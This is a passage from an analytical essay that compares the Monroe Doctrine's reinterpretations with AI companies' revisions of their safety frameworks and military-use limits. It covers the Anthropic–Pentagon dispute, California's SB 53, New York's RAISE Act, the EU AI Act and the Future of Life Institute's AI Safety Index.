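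Even the limits may have been negotiable. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company to ask for an exception to one of them. He took this as a demand for a veto during operations, which would alarm any commander, while Lin described it as an offer of flexibility. Both descriptions are fair, and a supplier that wants to reassure an army should probably write down its exceptions in advance.

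Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons may also be temporary. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company considers AI "not yet reliable enough" for such weapons, but opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. If reliability is its only objection to autonomous weapons, Anthropic could drop the limit after good test results and truthfully say that its reasoning had not changed.

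Anthropic was defending its right to forbid certain uses of Claude. But it cannot see how the Pentagon uses the model, and it has no technical means of enforcing its usage terms, so it might never have found out about a violation.

| Company | Kind of change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Text deleted, February 2025 | A promise of oversight and respect for international law, with no named exclusions |
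| OpenAI | Text deleted, January 2024; the rest read more narrowly from December 2024 | A general ban on developing or using weapons, with separate terms for the Pentagon |
| Meta | Exception added, November 2024 | A ban on military use for everyone except approved governments and their contractors |
| Anthropic | Exceptions added from 2024; most other limits on military users offered up in 2025–2026 | No mass surveillance of Americans and no lethal autonomous warfare |

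### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon maintained that it wanted neither of the uses Anthropic had forbidden. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate "without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On that account, the dispute was about who decides how the tools are used. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, from March, summarised the department's position as being that it, not a private company, must judge what its AI tools can safely do.

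A serious democratic argument supports this. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and the appeals court gave the president and the defence secretary the job of balancing the risks. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's policies, adds a practical worry in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. An army that has built its planning around one model cannot easily replace it during a war. Authoritarian governments are unlikely to face such objections from their own suppliers.

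But a limit that both sides sign before the work begins is hardly a veto in the middle of a battle. The Pentagon knew about these two limits when it bought Claude, and it had other suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei that the others had never raised such concerns. The argument from need would be much stronger if there were only one capable company, or if all of them refused.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's order. Altman said it respected two principles, no domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, and that the Pentagon already reflected both in law and policy. Amodei told his staff that the deal's technical safeguards were "safety theater". The more important difference is that Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even for lawful uses, while a limit that depends on existing law and policy gets weaker if a later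 government relaxes them.

OpenAI's readiness also shows that one company's refusal can achieve little by itself. Anthropic used much the same reasoning when it gave up most of its promise to pause in version 3.0 of its safety policy, published on 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth. Two days later the company refused to drop its military limits, although rivals were just as free to step in.

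Expected losses may explain some of the difference. A long pause could have lost Anthropic its place among the leading developers, while the military limits put particular customers at risk. But keeping the limits was also expensive, as the company told the court that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The limits were probably also harder to abandon because they were short and Anthropic had written them into its contracts. It would have had to drop them in public, under an ultimatum, and could not have described the change as a clarification.

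Google's ban faced no comparable test. No government is reported to have threatened the company in 2025, and it dropped the list when military work had become attractive and its competitors were already doing it. A ban that lasts only until customers appear gives little assurance, because it would not have mattered before then. Anthropic's two limits have lasted longer under much greater pressure, but they protect people from correspondingly little.

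## When the law enforces a published promise

The Pentagon had agreed to Anthropic's military limits in a contract, but only the company signs a safety framework. Monroe's message was also one-sided. A court can still sometimes enforce a one-sided promise against whoever made it, and can decide for itself what the promise means.

### France's promise to stop testing

In the early 1970s France was testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. Australia and New Zealand sued France in the United Nations' main court in May 1973. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and sent no lawyers. But during 1974 its president and ministers announced several times that it was ready to test underground, and that the atmospheric tests planned for that summer would be the last.

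Australia's attorney-general told the Australian Senate that the French foreign minister's statement "falls far short of an undertaking". The International Court of Justice nevertheless found in *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974) that France had bound itself, and concluded by nine votes to six that Australia's claim therefore no longer had any object.

Under the court's test, a public declaration binds a state if the state intends to be bound by it. No other state has to offer anything in return, accept the declaration or reply. Judges work out the intention from the words and the circumstances, and they read the declaration narrowly if it limits the state's freedom.

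In June, a French diplomatic note described the summer's tests as the last "in the normal course of events", which could have served as an escape clause. At a press conference in October, the defence minister acknowledged that he had left those words out. The court took this, together with an unqualified statement by the president, to mean that the promise had no such condition. It added that France had not kept "an arbitrary power of reconsideration". J. Reuben Clark had insisted in 1928 that the United States alone determined how to apply the Monroe Doctrine, but France could not claim the same control over its promise.

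France probably did not intend to create a legal duty, since it had always maintained that its tests broke no law. The court relied heavily on the fact that other states might trust the president's statements, and it held France only to those statements. When France announced a new series of underground tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the court to reopen its case, but the court refused because the 1974 judgment concerned atmospheric tests.

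The International Law Commission (2006), a UN body of legal experts, drew up ten guiding principles from this judgment and other cases. A declaration creates an obligation only if its terms are clear and specific. It places no duty on other states unless they clearly accept one. The state that made it cannot revoke it arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on what the declaration said about ending it, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

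Many official promises fail this test. In the 1986 Nicaragua case, for example, the court found that the political promises Nicaragua's new government had made to the Organization of American States were not legally binding.

### Testing the 1823 message

Nobody had written these principles in 1823, so applying them to Monroe is only hypothetical. He had the authority to bind his country, and he spoke publicly. The difficulty is what he said, which DocsTeach's *Monroe Doctrine* reproduces.

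The ban on new colonies would have placed a duty on European powers, but they never clearly accepted it, and Salisbury expressly denied in 1895 that the doctrine was international law. Monroe did not promise to act on his other warnings, so Colombia could not have used them to claim US help in 1824.

Monroe's statement about Europe's existing colonies is a much better candidate for a binding promise. "We have not interfered and shall not interfere" is clear, covers the future and concerns only US conduct. A court would still have to decide whether Monroe was accepting a legal duty or describing a policy. If he was accepting a duty, the United States would have needed a good reason to revoke it before going to war with Spain over Cuba in 1898. It could have argued that circumstances had changed in 75 years.

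Monroe's promise of neutrality between Spain and its former colonies would have bound the United States much less, because it had an escape clause. His promise not to interfere inside Europe is also weaker, because he presented it as a description of existing policy.

Later presidents let lapse the parts of Monroe's message that might have bound the United States. They kept extending its warnings, which could not have bound anybody without other countries' consent.

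Such consent is possible. In 1945 President Harry Truman claimed the resources of the seabed off the US coast. Other states made similar claims, and a convention adopted the basic rule in 1958. The International Law Commission treats Truman's claim as an example of a one-sided claim that helped create a new legal rule. Alejandro Álvarez had hoped the Monroe Doctrine would develop in much the same way, but Latin American governments obtained separate treaties instead.

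### California's SB 53

The rules on declarations apply only to states, so a company's promises need another legal basis. The California Legislature provided one in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. Legislators noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

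The law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the important duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. A well-funded laboratory with no products could therefore build a very powerful model without being subject to those duties.

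A large developer must do the following:

1. Publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of model weights and dangers from using models internally.
2. Follow that framework.
3. Review it at least once a year and, after a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
4. Publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk.
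5. Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework, although there is a defence for reasonable statements made in good faith.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident of certain kinds. OpenAI's framework sets a much higher threshold, so the law can make a company address smaller disasters than it had chosen to plan for.

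Only California's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. A million dollars is trivial to the leading developers, so the bad publicity from losing a case would probably matter more.

The protection for employees may prove more useful than the penalty. If staff who assess or manage serious safety risks report a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority, the law forbids the company from punishing them for it. Outsiders usually cannot see whether a company is following its framework, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed, but these employees often can.

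SB 53 also changes who settles the meaning of an ambiguous clause. Previously, a company could choose its own reading, and critics could only complain. The attorney general can now ask a judge to decide what the company promised. But judges still have to work with the company's words, and a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk gives them little to enforce.

The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, an exception that could matter for military work. If the Pentagon obtained a contract term incompatible with a company's safety framework, the company could argue that California had no power to make it follow the framework.

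### New York and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She thought the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

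The New York State Senate's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of SB 53, including the duty to justify changes within 30 days. But California asks how a company "approaches" the ten subjects, while New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A company can have an approach to stolen model weights without having done much about them, so New York's wording is harder to satisfy with good intentions alone.

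New York also lets its financial regulator write rules under the act, which could settle some disputes about meaning before anyone goes to court. Sources differ on the maximum penalties. BillTrack50 gives $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* gives $1 million per violation.

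The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most powerful general-purpose models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can sign to show how they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses must still comply with the law and prove in some other way that it does.

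| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Size of model | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Strictest duties presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Changes to a framework | Publish and justify within 30 days | Publish and justify within 30 days | Under the code, record what changed and why |
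| Reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Includes the financial regulator | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations, depending on the source | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

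The maximum European fine for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. The source of the duty matters even more than the size of the fine. In California a company must follow the framework it has written, so a weaker framework means a weaker duty. In Europe the AI Act itself imposes the duty to reduce systemic risk, so a company cannot weaken that duty by editing its own document.

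These laws have had little time to show whether they work. New York has nothing to enforce yet, and the Commission gained the power to impose fines only four months ago. California's first annual reports on safety incidents and on employees' complaints are due in January 2027.

### Could Washington override the states?

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the RAISE Act. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to override it.

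In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released one of at least two proposals drafted by members of Congress. It would override some state laws for three years. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", but would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

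A Senate draft would go further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators wanted to override state AI laws, but also to impose a duty of care on companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Congress has passed neither proposal. Meanwhile, more states have acted, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois with California and New York as states that have enacted oversight of frontier AI.

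Pre-emption could therefore strengthen or weaken companies' promises. A federal duty of care would not depend on what a company had chosen to write. But if Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing it with something comparable, American law would again leave most safety frameworks to the companies that wrote them.

### Rewriting the promise, or keeping two

Even under SB 53, a company may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification. The justification can come up to 30 days after the change, and the attorney general does not have to approve it. The law also does not require a list of edits, so some of the incomplete explanations that Zhu found might well satisfy it.

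A company can also put its legal duties in one document and its ambitions in another. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53. It kept the Responsible Scaling Policy, which still contained its promise to pause, as a separate voluntary policy that could go beyond the law or differ from it. Two months later, Anthropic withdrew most of that promise by changing the voluntary policy. OpenAI also keeps its compliance document separate from its Preparedness Framework.

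Companies have a decent reason to keep two documents. If every ambitious sentence could lead to a lawsuit, a company's lawyers would remove them. Having two documents lets the company try a stricter practice without risking a penalty if it fails. But readers may assume the law enforces the more ambitious promise, when it may enforce only the modest one.

Despite this separation, SB 53 might also cover the Responsible Scaling Policy. The law defines a framework by its contents, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the policy arguably fits that description. The attorney general could argue that Anthropic has to follow both documents. Anthropic could reply that the law requires "a" framework and that it has designated one. Anthropic's reading seems more natural, but a court could adopt either.

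The ban on false statements is harder to avoid, because it covers what a developer says in any document about how it manages catastrophic risk. If a company claimed to be following its voluntary policy while ignoring it, the attorney general could sue over the claim.

### Deceptive promises

Consumer-protection law is another way to enforce a published promise, and SB 53 doesn't rule it out. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a business that misleads reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their choices. It has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies, which are also promises that a company writes itself and publishes on its website.

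In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading courses. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information, then rented it to marketers, and later rewrote its policy to allow this. The FTC objected that Gateway had broken its promise and had applied the new policy to people who had given their information under the old one. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

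A safety framework would be harder to enforce because the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and probably few people subscribe to a chatbot because its maker has promised to pause training. A business customer that chose a supplier for its safety record would make a better witness. Investors in a listed company such as Anthropic could also sue over false statements that affected the value of their shares.

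Deception law works best against quiet non-use, where a company leaves a promise on its website after it has stopped keeping it. It can also apply to a company that never meant to keep its promise, if someone can prove what its executives intended. It is much less useful against an honest change of mind, because a company that announces it will no longer pause is telling the truth, even though it may disappoint the people who trusted it.

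## The cases compared: leadership, market and wording

The law does little to stop presidents or companies from openly changing their positions, and many of these promises changed that way. New leaders, new conditions or wording that was loose from the start could explain the changes.

The table below lists the main changes. A leader counts as new if the president or chief executive had changed since the last official interpretation of the promise. "Changed conditions" means a marked shift in the promise-maker's power, its market or the dangers it faced. The table omits Lyndon Johnson's 1965 doctrine because he did not cite Monroe.

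| Change | Age of the promise | What happened to the words | New leader? | Changed conditions? | Who could object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polk's revival, 1845 | 22 years | New reading | Yes | Yes: disputes over Texas and Oregon | Britain, France, Congress |
| Olney's demand for arbitration, 1895 | 72 years | New reading | No | Yes: a richer United States | Britain |
| Roosevelt's police power, 1904 | 81 years | New reading | No | Yes: blockade, canal | Senate, Latin American governments |
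| Non-intervention treaty, 1933 | 110 years | Separate treaty | Yes | Yes: failed occupations, weaker European creditors | Every party to the treaty |
| Dulles on Guatemala, 1954 | 130 years | New reading | Yes | Yes: Cold War | United Nations, OAS |
| Kerry's disavowal, 2013 | 190 years | Disowned | Yes | Yes: Soviet collapse, Chinese lending | Congress |
| Trump's revival and corollary, 2018–2025 | 194 years | Revival, new claims | Yes | No clear shift | Congress, Latin American governments |
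| OpenAI's military ban, 2024 | Unclear | Deletion | No | Unclear | Press, staff |
| Meta's military ban, 2024 | 16 months | Exception | No | Yes: rivals took military work | Press, staff |
| Google's weapons ban, 2025 | 80 months | Deletion | No | Yes: rivals took military work | Press, staff |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | 9 months | Amendment | No | Yes: more rivals | Press, campaigners |
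| White House commitments of 2023, by 2025 | 20 months | Non-use | Yes: new US president | No clear shift | The government |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | 16 months | Amendment, exception | No | Yes: more rivals | Press, campaigners |
| Anthropic's pause promise, 2026 | 29 months | Rewrite | No | Yes: fiercer competition | Staff, campaigners |
| Meta's framework, 2026 | 14 months | Amendment | No | Yes: rivals had loosened theirs | Press, campaigners |
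| OpenAI's promise to assist a rival, 2026 | 8 years | Non-use | No | Yes: a large business with investors | Press, campaigners |
| Anthropic's two military limits, 2026 | About 2 years | None | No | Yes: Pentagon ultimatum | Pentagon, courts |

In nearly every row the maker could change the promise alone. The main exception is the treaty of 1933, which needed other governments' signatures.

The last row records a promise that survived, which leaves sixteen changes. Thirteen followed changed conditions and six followed a new leader, with four counted in both groups. OpenAI's deletion of the words "military and warfare" did not clearly follow either.

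These counts depend on debatable choices. Counting secretaries of state as leaders would give Olney's row a new leader too, since he was new to the post under a president who had earlier preferred friendly neutrality. If a new US president counts as new leadership for companies, four more changes followed both new leadership and changed conditions: Google's two, OpenAI's new framework and OpenAI's neglect of its promise to assist a rival. Changed conditions are also easy to find in hindsight, especially over 72 years.

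How long each commitment lasted depends on what counts as a major change. Monroe's message lasted about 72 years if the first major change was Olney's reading, but only 22 if it was Polk's. Anthropic's promise lasted 29 months if the first was version 3.0, but only 13 if it was the competitor clause. Monroe's message therefore lasted about 30 times as long by the longer figures and about 20 times as long by the shorter ones. Among the AI promises, the two from 2018 lasted between six and eight years, while the dated ones from 2023 onwards all changed within 29 months. The older promises were not obviously firmer, but there was probably much less money to be made by breaking them until the AI boom of the 2020s.

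### Why the counts are not a rate

These cases don't establish that sixteen out of seventeen promises change in general, because people write about promises that changed, while a company that quietly keeps its word for five years attracts little attention. The failure rate depends on how many promises were made in total, including those nobody wrote about. Ten broken promises would be a failure rate of 83% if companies made twelve, but only 10% if they made a hundred.

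The table includes only four of the twelve frameworks that METR compared. The cases are also not independent. All seven changes to the Monroe Doctrine concern the same message, and AI companies copy one another. Google published the second version of its safety framework on 4 February 2025, the same day it deleted its weapons ban, so two of the rows may reflect one shift in the company's thinking.

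Zhu's study of framework revisions has a much larger sample, but its percentages describe only the commitments that changed. To get a proper rate, someone would have to list every promise companies had made by a certain date and follow all of them, including the dull ones.

### A wider sample

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, whose selection did not depend on whether they had changed a promise. The institute chose them in April 2026, mainly for the capability of their models and their continued investment, and included at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five answered.

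Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. They applied absolute standards and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the six results.

| Company | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Promise to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
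| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Weakened |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Weakened |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Weakened |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | Weakened |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No framework |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No clear promise |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No framework |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No framework |

The index gives OpenAI a C in its scorecard but a C+ in its text. More importantly, it reports that four of the five companies with a framework had weakened or voided a promise to pause. The fifth, xAI, had little to weaken because, under its framework, the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks a test identifies.

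Four out of four is not conclusive, because these are leading companies that face unusually strong competitive pressure and watch each other closely. The grades also don't measure whether a company keeps its promises. Anthropic received the best mark for its framework a few months after giving up most of its promise to pause, because reviewers found its definitions, thresholds and accountability more detailed than any other company's.

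The institute is also an advocate. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and its co-founder Max Tegmark is among the critics of Anthropic's retreat. Companies earn credit on one of the index's indicators for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The outside experts set the grades, but the institute chose the indicators and wrote the summary.

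That summary is sometimes stronger than the evidence behind it. It says reviewers think the four companies' retreats have "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the detailed findings attribute those words to one reviewer, who was writing about Anthropic. On the index's web page, the Future of Life Institute quotes Stuart Russell, one of the experts, as saying that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", but the frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta do not go that far.

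### What Google DeepMind changed

According to the index, Google DeepMind went from promising a pause in 2024 to saying one was possible, and then to making no commitment.

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, covers the case where a model reaches a warning level before the safeguards are ready. The index quotes the statement that the company "would put on hold further deployment or development", but the sentence continues "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. Google DeepMind therefore never promised that it would always pause, though it did promise that models would not reach the dangerous level without appropriate security. *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an online post from the week before the Seoul summit, already complained that the document "doesn't contain commitments".

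In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote only that its response to a warning "may involve" a hold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, doesn't mention pausing. It still requires an internal body's approval before a dangerous model is released. It also makes further development acceptable only if security is adequate, but doesn't specify what happens if it isn't.

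Version 3.1 also lets Google DeepMind compare itself with its rivals. The company may judge its security adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. When assessing the risk of a release, it may consider whether a rival's equally capable model has weaker protection. For models that could fully automate a team of its AI researchers, the company recommends strong security but emphasises that the whole field must adopt it. Anthropic had taken a similar position two months earlier.

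The first version also set a goal of running new tests whenever effective computing power had grown sixfold and after every three months of further training. Version 3.1 has no such schedule, but it covers harmful manipulation and models that might undermine human control, and it requires approval for risky uses inside Google. The index is right that the promise to pause became weaker, but it overstates how firm the original was.

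### What Meta changed

Version 1.1 of Meta's framework (Meta, 2025) labelled the highest level of risk "Stop development" and the level below it "Do not release". The index dates this version to July 2025, while another archive dates it to February. In April 2026, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the two labels with "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". The index treats this as the loss of Meta's only firm promise to halt.

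The labels became softer, but the rules under them changed less. Version 1.1 required Meta to stop only until it had "identified" adequate safeguards. Under version 2, Meta may continue development only if it has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. This still implies a halt if the safeguards are not ready, and arguably a longer one, since validating a safeguard takes more work than identifying it.

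Meta also made the highest level easier to reach. Version 1.1 required a model to "uniquely enable" a route to catastrophe, whereas version 2 requires only that continued development could "substantially contribute" to one. Meta added loss of human control to its list of dangers too.

Other edits loosened the wording. Version 1.1 restricted access to the most dangerous models to "a small number of experts", while version 2 calls for "heightened access controls". Version 2's new table also permits development if risks are within "acceptable levels", which is vaguer than the rule in the main text. Meta presented the new version as "more rigorous", and on several points it was. The change looks mixed, and the index's recommendations to Meta don't include restoring the pause. Meta's row therefore belongs in the table as a change, but it is poor evidence of a retreat.

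### Promises that cost more when they fall due

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if its maker has good reason to announce it and later to abandon it. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the idea famous in 1977.

Suppose a promise to pause earns a company $10 million in goodwill. Pausing would cost it $50 million in sales, and breaking the promise would cost it $20 million in lost trust. The promise looks cheap at first because the company may never have to pause. If a pause does fall due, the company already has the goodwill and saves $30 million by breaking the promise, even if it made the promise sincerely.

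Anthropic's change in February 2026 fits this well. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the company lowered none of its existing safeguards. It gave up the promises that were about to become burdensome.

Google DeepMind fits too, though the evidence is thinner. In May 2024 it aimed to have its framework working by early 2025, but in February 2025, just as the framework was due to take effect, it weakened the wording about a pause. Google kept its weapons ban when it lost one contract, but dropped it when its main competitors were selling to the military.

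The idea also explains half of Monroe's message, the promise to leave Europe's colonies alone. That promise required little of a weak country, but it had become an obstacle by 1898, when the United States went to war with Spain over Cuba. The idea does not explain the warnings to Europe, because enforcing them became easier as the country grew. Polk, Olney and Roosevelt were claiming something new rather than escaping a burden.

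A company is more likely to retreat from a commitment when keeping it becomes more expensive, but other considerations can outweigh the expense. Anthropic's military limits are the clearest example, because the company kept them at great expense. OpenAI also slowed down in August 2026, when its rule to halt became expensive to follow.

### Leaders who pay for backing down

Public embarrassment may explain why leaders keep some promises and change others. Political scientists use the term "audience costs", associated with James Fearon's 1994 work, for the political damage leaders suffer at home when they back down in public. If that damage is large, we would expect leaders to keep short, famous promises and quietly change obscure ones.

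Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 is consistent with people avoiding embarrassment, since the company could have dropped its two short limits only in public. OpenAI never withdrew its promise to assist a rival but stopped mentioning it, so it had no reversal to announce. Zhu's finding that companies failed to identify weakenings more often than strengthenings also fits. Most presidents who changed the Monroe Doctrine claimed to be following it, which spared them from admitting a reversal.

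But several makers of commitments reversed themselves openly and seem to have suffered little for it. Google deleted its weapons ban and explained why in a blog post. Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its safety policy at length, and its share offering later that year still broke records. Kerry's audience applauded when he disowned the doctrine, and Trump boasted of having gone beyond it.

The likely reason is that there is more than one audience. Investors and military customers may welcome a change that staff dislike, and Google's staff had lost much of their influence by 2025. Audiences can also punish restraint. Kennedy's critics wanted him to enforce the doctrine against Cuba, while the Latin Americans who had suffered most from it had no vote in US elections. Public pressure helps to keep a promise only if the people the promise benefits can penalize those who break it.

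### Vague and exact words

Critics of AI companies most often cite loose wording as the explanation. The index's reviewers complained that frameworks rarely contain numbers, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards.

Wording seems to affect how a promise changes more than whether it changes. Those who made loosely worded promises usually reinterpreted the text without changing it. Roosevelt could derive a police power from Monroe's message because Monroe had not said how the United States should treat its neighbours. OpenAI could work on anti-drone systems without dropping its weapons ban because it had not defined a weapon. If the wording was exact, the maker had to edit it or risk an obvious breach, as when Anthropic deleted its sixfold testing buffer and Google its list of forbidden uses.

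Exact wording does not guarantee that a promise will last. Monroe's "shall not interfere" was as clear as anything in his message, but later presidents let it lapse. Most presidents before 1895 had little need for the freedom that Monroe's vaguer wording gave them, so vagueness does not bring change by itself either.

An exact promise can also be too narrow to prevent what people fear. The Future of Life Institute recounts an interview about a strike during the US campaign against Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. Asked about Claude's possible role, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used it, but maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. If a human did make that decision, the strike fell outside Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons.

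Of the three explanations, rising cost best explains when the AI commitments changed, and wording best explains the form those changes took. Audience costs explain a few cases well and several badly.

### Where the comparison fails

The Monroe Doctrine and the AI promises mostly moved in opposite directions. The United States claimed more authority over other countries as its power grew, while competition led AI companies to narrow their promises about their own conduct. Growth also affects a company differently from a country. Anthropic was much stronger in 2026 than in 2023 but still had close rivals, whereas by the early twentieth century the United States had none in the Americas.

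"Shrinking" is also too simple a word for what happened to the frameworks. Google DeepMind and Meta added new dangers to their lists but softened their language about stopping.

The AI cases cannot show how new leaders affect companies, because none of the company changes in the table followed the arrival of a new chief executive. Altman, Amodei, Pichai and Zuckerberg ran their companies both before and after the changes. The closest case was Altman's brief dismissal in 2023. The Monroe Doctrine offers more evidence about leaders because it lasted through dozens of presidencies, although other conditions changed over the same years.

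AI companies revise their commitments by publishing new numbered versions, while presidents reinterpreted a single text, and each new interpretation needed an argument and an occasion to make it. This probably explains much of why the commitments have changed faster than the doctrine did. AI technology also changes faster than diplomacy did in the nineteenth century, and a rule about testing models can be out of date within a year.

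That last point matters most for judging companies fairly. Monroe's successors had no test results showing that his message was mistaken, whereas AI developers do learn that a test doesn't work, a threshold measures the wrong thing, or a safeguard is useless, so a company that never revised its framework would be following rules it knew to be bad.

### Evidence or evasion?

Four questions can help to separate a revision that answers new evidence from one that avoids a burden:

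1. Did the maker name the rule it was changing and publish the evidence against it?
2. Would the old rule soon have delayed something the maker wanted to do?
3. Did the maker find another way to serve the old rule's purpose?
4. Has evidence also led the maker to tighten rules at its own expense?

Anthropic's removal of the sixfold buffer does fairly well, because the company named the change, gave a technical reason and kept regular tests. Some doubt remains, since it had just broken the rule in one area. Its May 2025 decision to exclude more insiders from the threats its security standard covers does worse. Anthropic gave its reasons, but it made the change just before the standard first applied and did not replace the lost protection.

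OpenAI's February 2026 reading of its cybersecurity rule fails the second question badly because of its timing. Google DeepMind has trouble with the first question because the history of past changes in Version 3.1 does not mention that the wording about a pause was dropped. Meta gets some credit on the fourth because the revision that softened the labels also made its highest risk level easier to reach.

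Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is harder to classify. Anthropic explained the change openly and cited real evidence. But its models were approaching the thresholds, and the new reports inform the public but do not stop anything. Anthropic argued mainly from what rivals would do if it paused. That is a reason to change a policy, and Anthropic was honest to give it, but it does not show that the old safeguards were unnecessary.

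The questions also apply to the older cases. Roosevelt relied on a prediction about European creditors, and his new reading of the doctrine allowed him to do what he already wanted. By the early 1930s the United States had evidence that occupying its neighbours rarely achieved much, and it gave up a power it had claimed for itself.

A company can fail the second question without acting in bad faith, because it often learns that a rule is badly designed while testing a new model, which is also when the rule is most inconvenient. Suspicious timing therefore calls for a closer look by someone without a stake in the launch. Requiring an outside reviewer to approve a weaker rule before the company could apply it to a model already in testing would delay an honest company by a few weeks, but it would remove a dishonest company's main reason for making the change.
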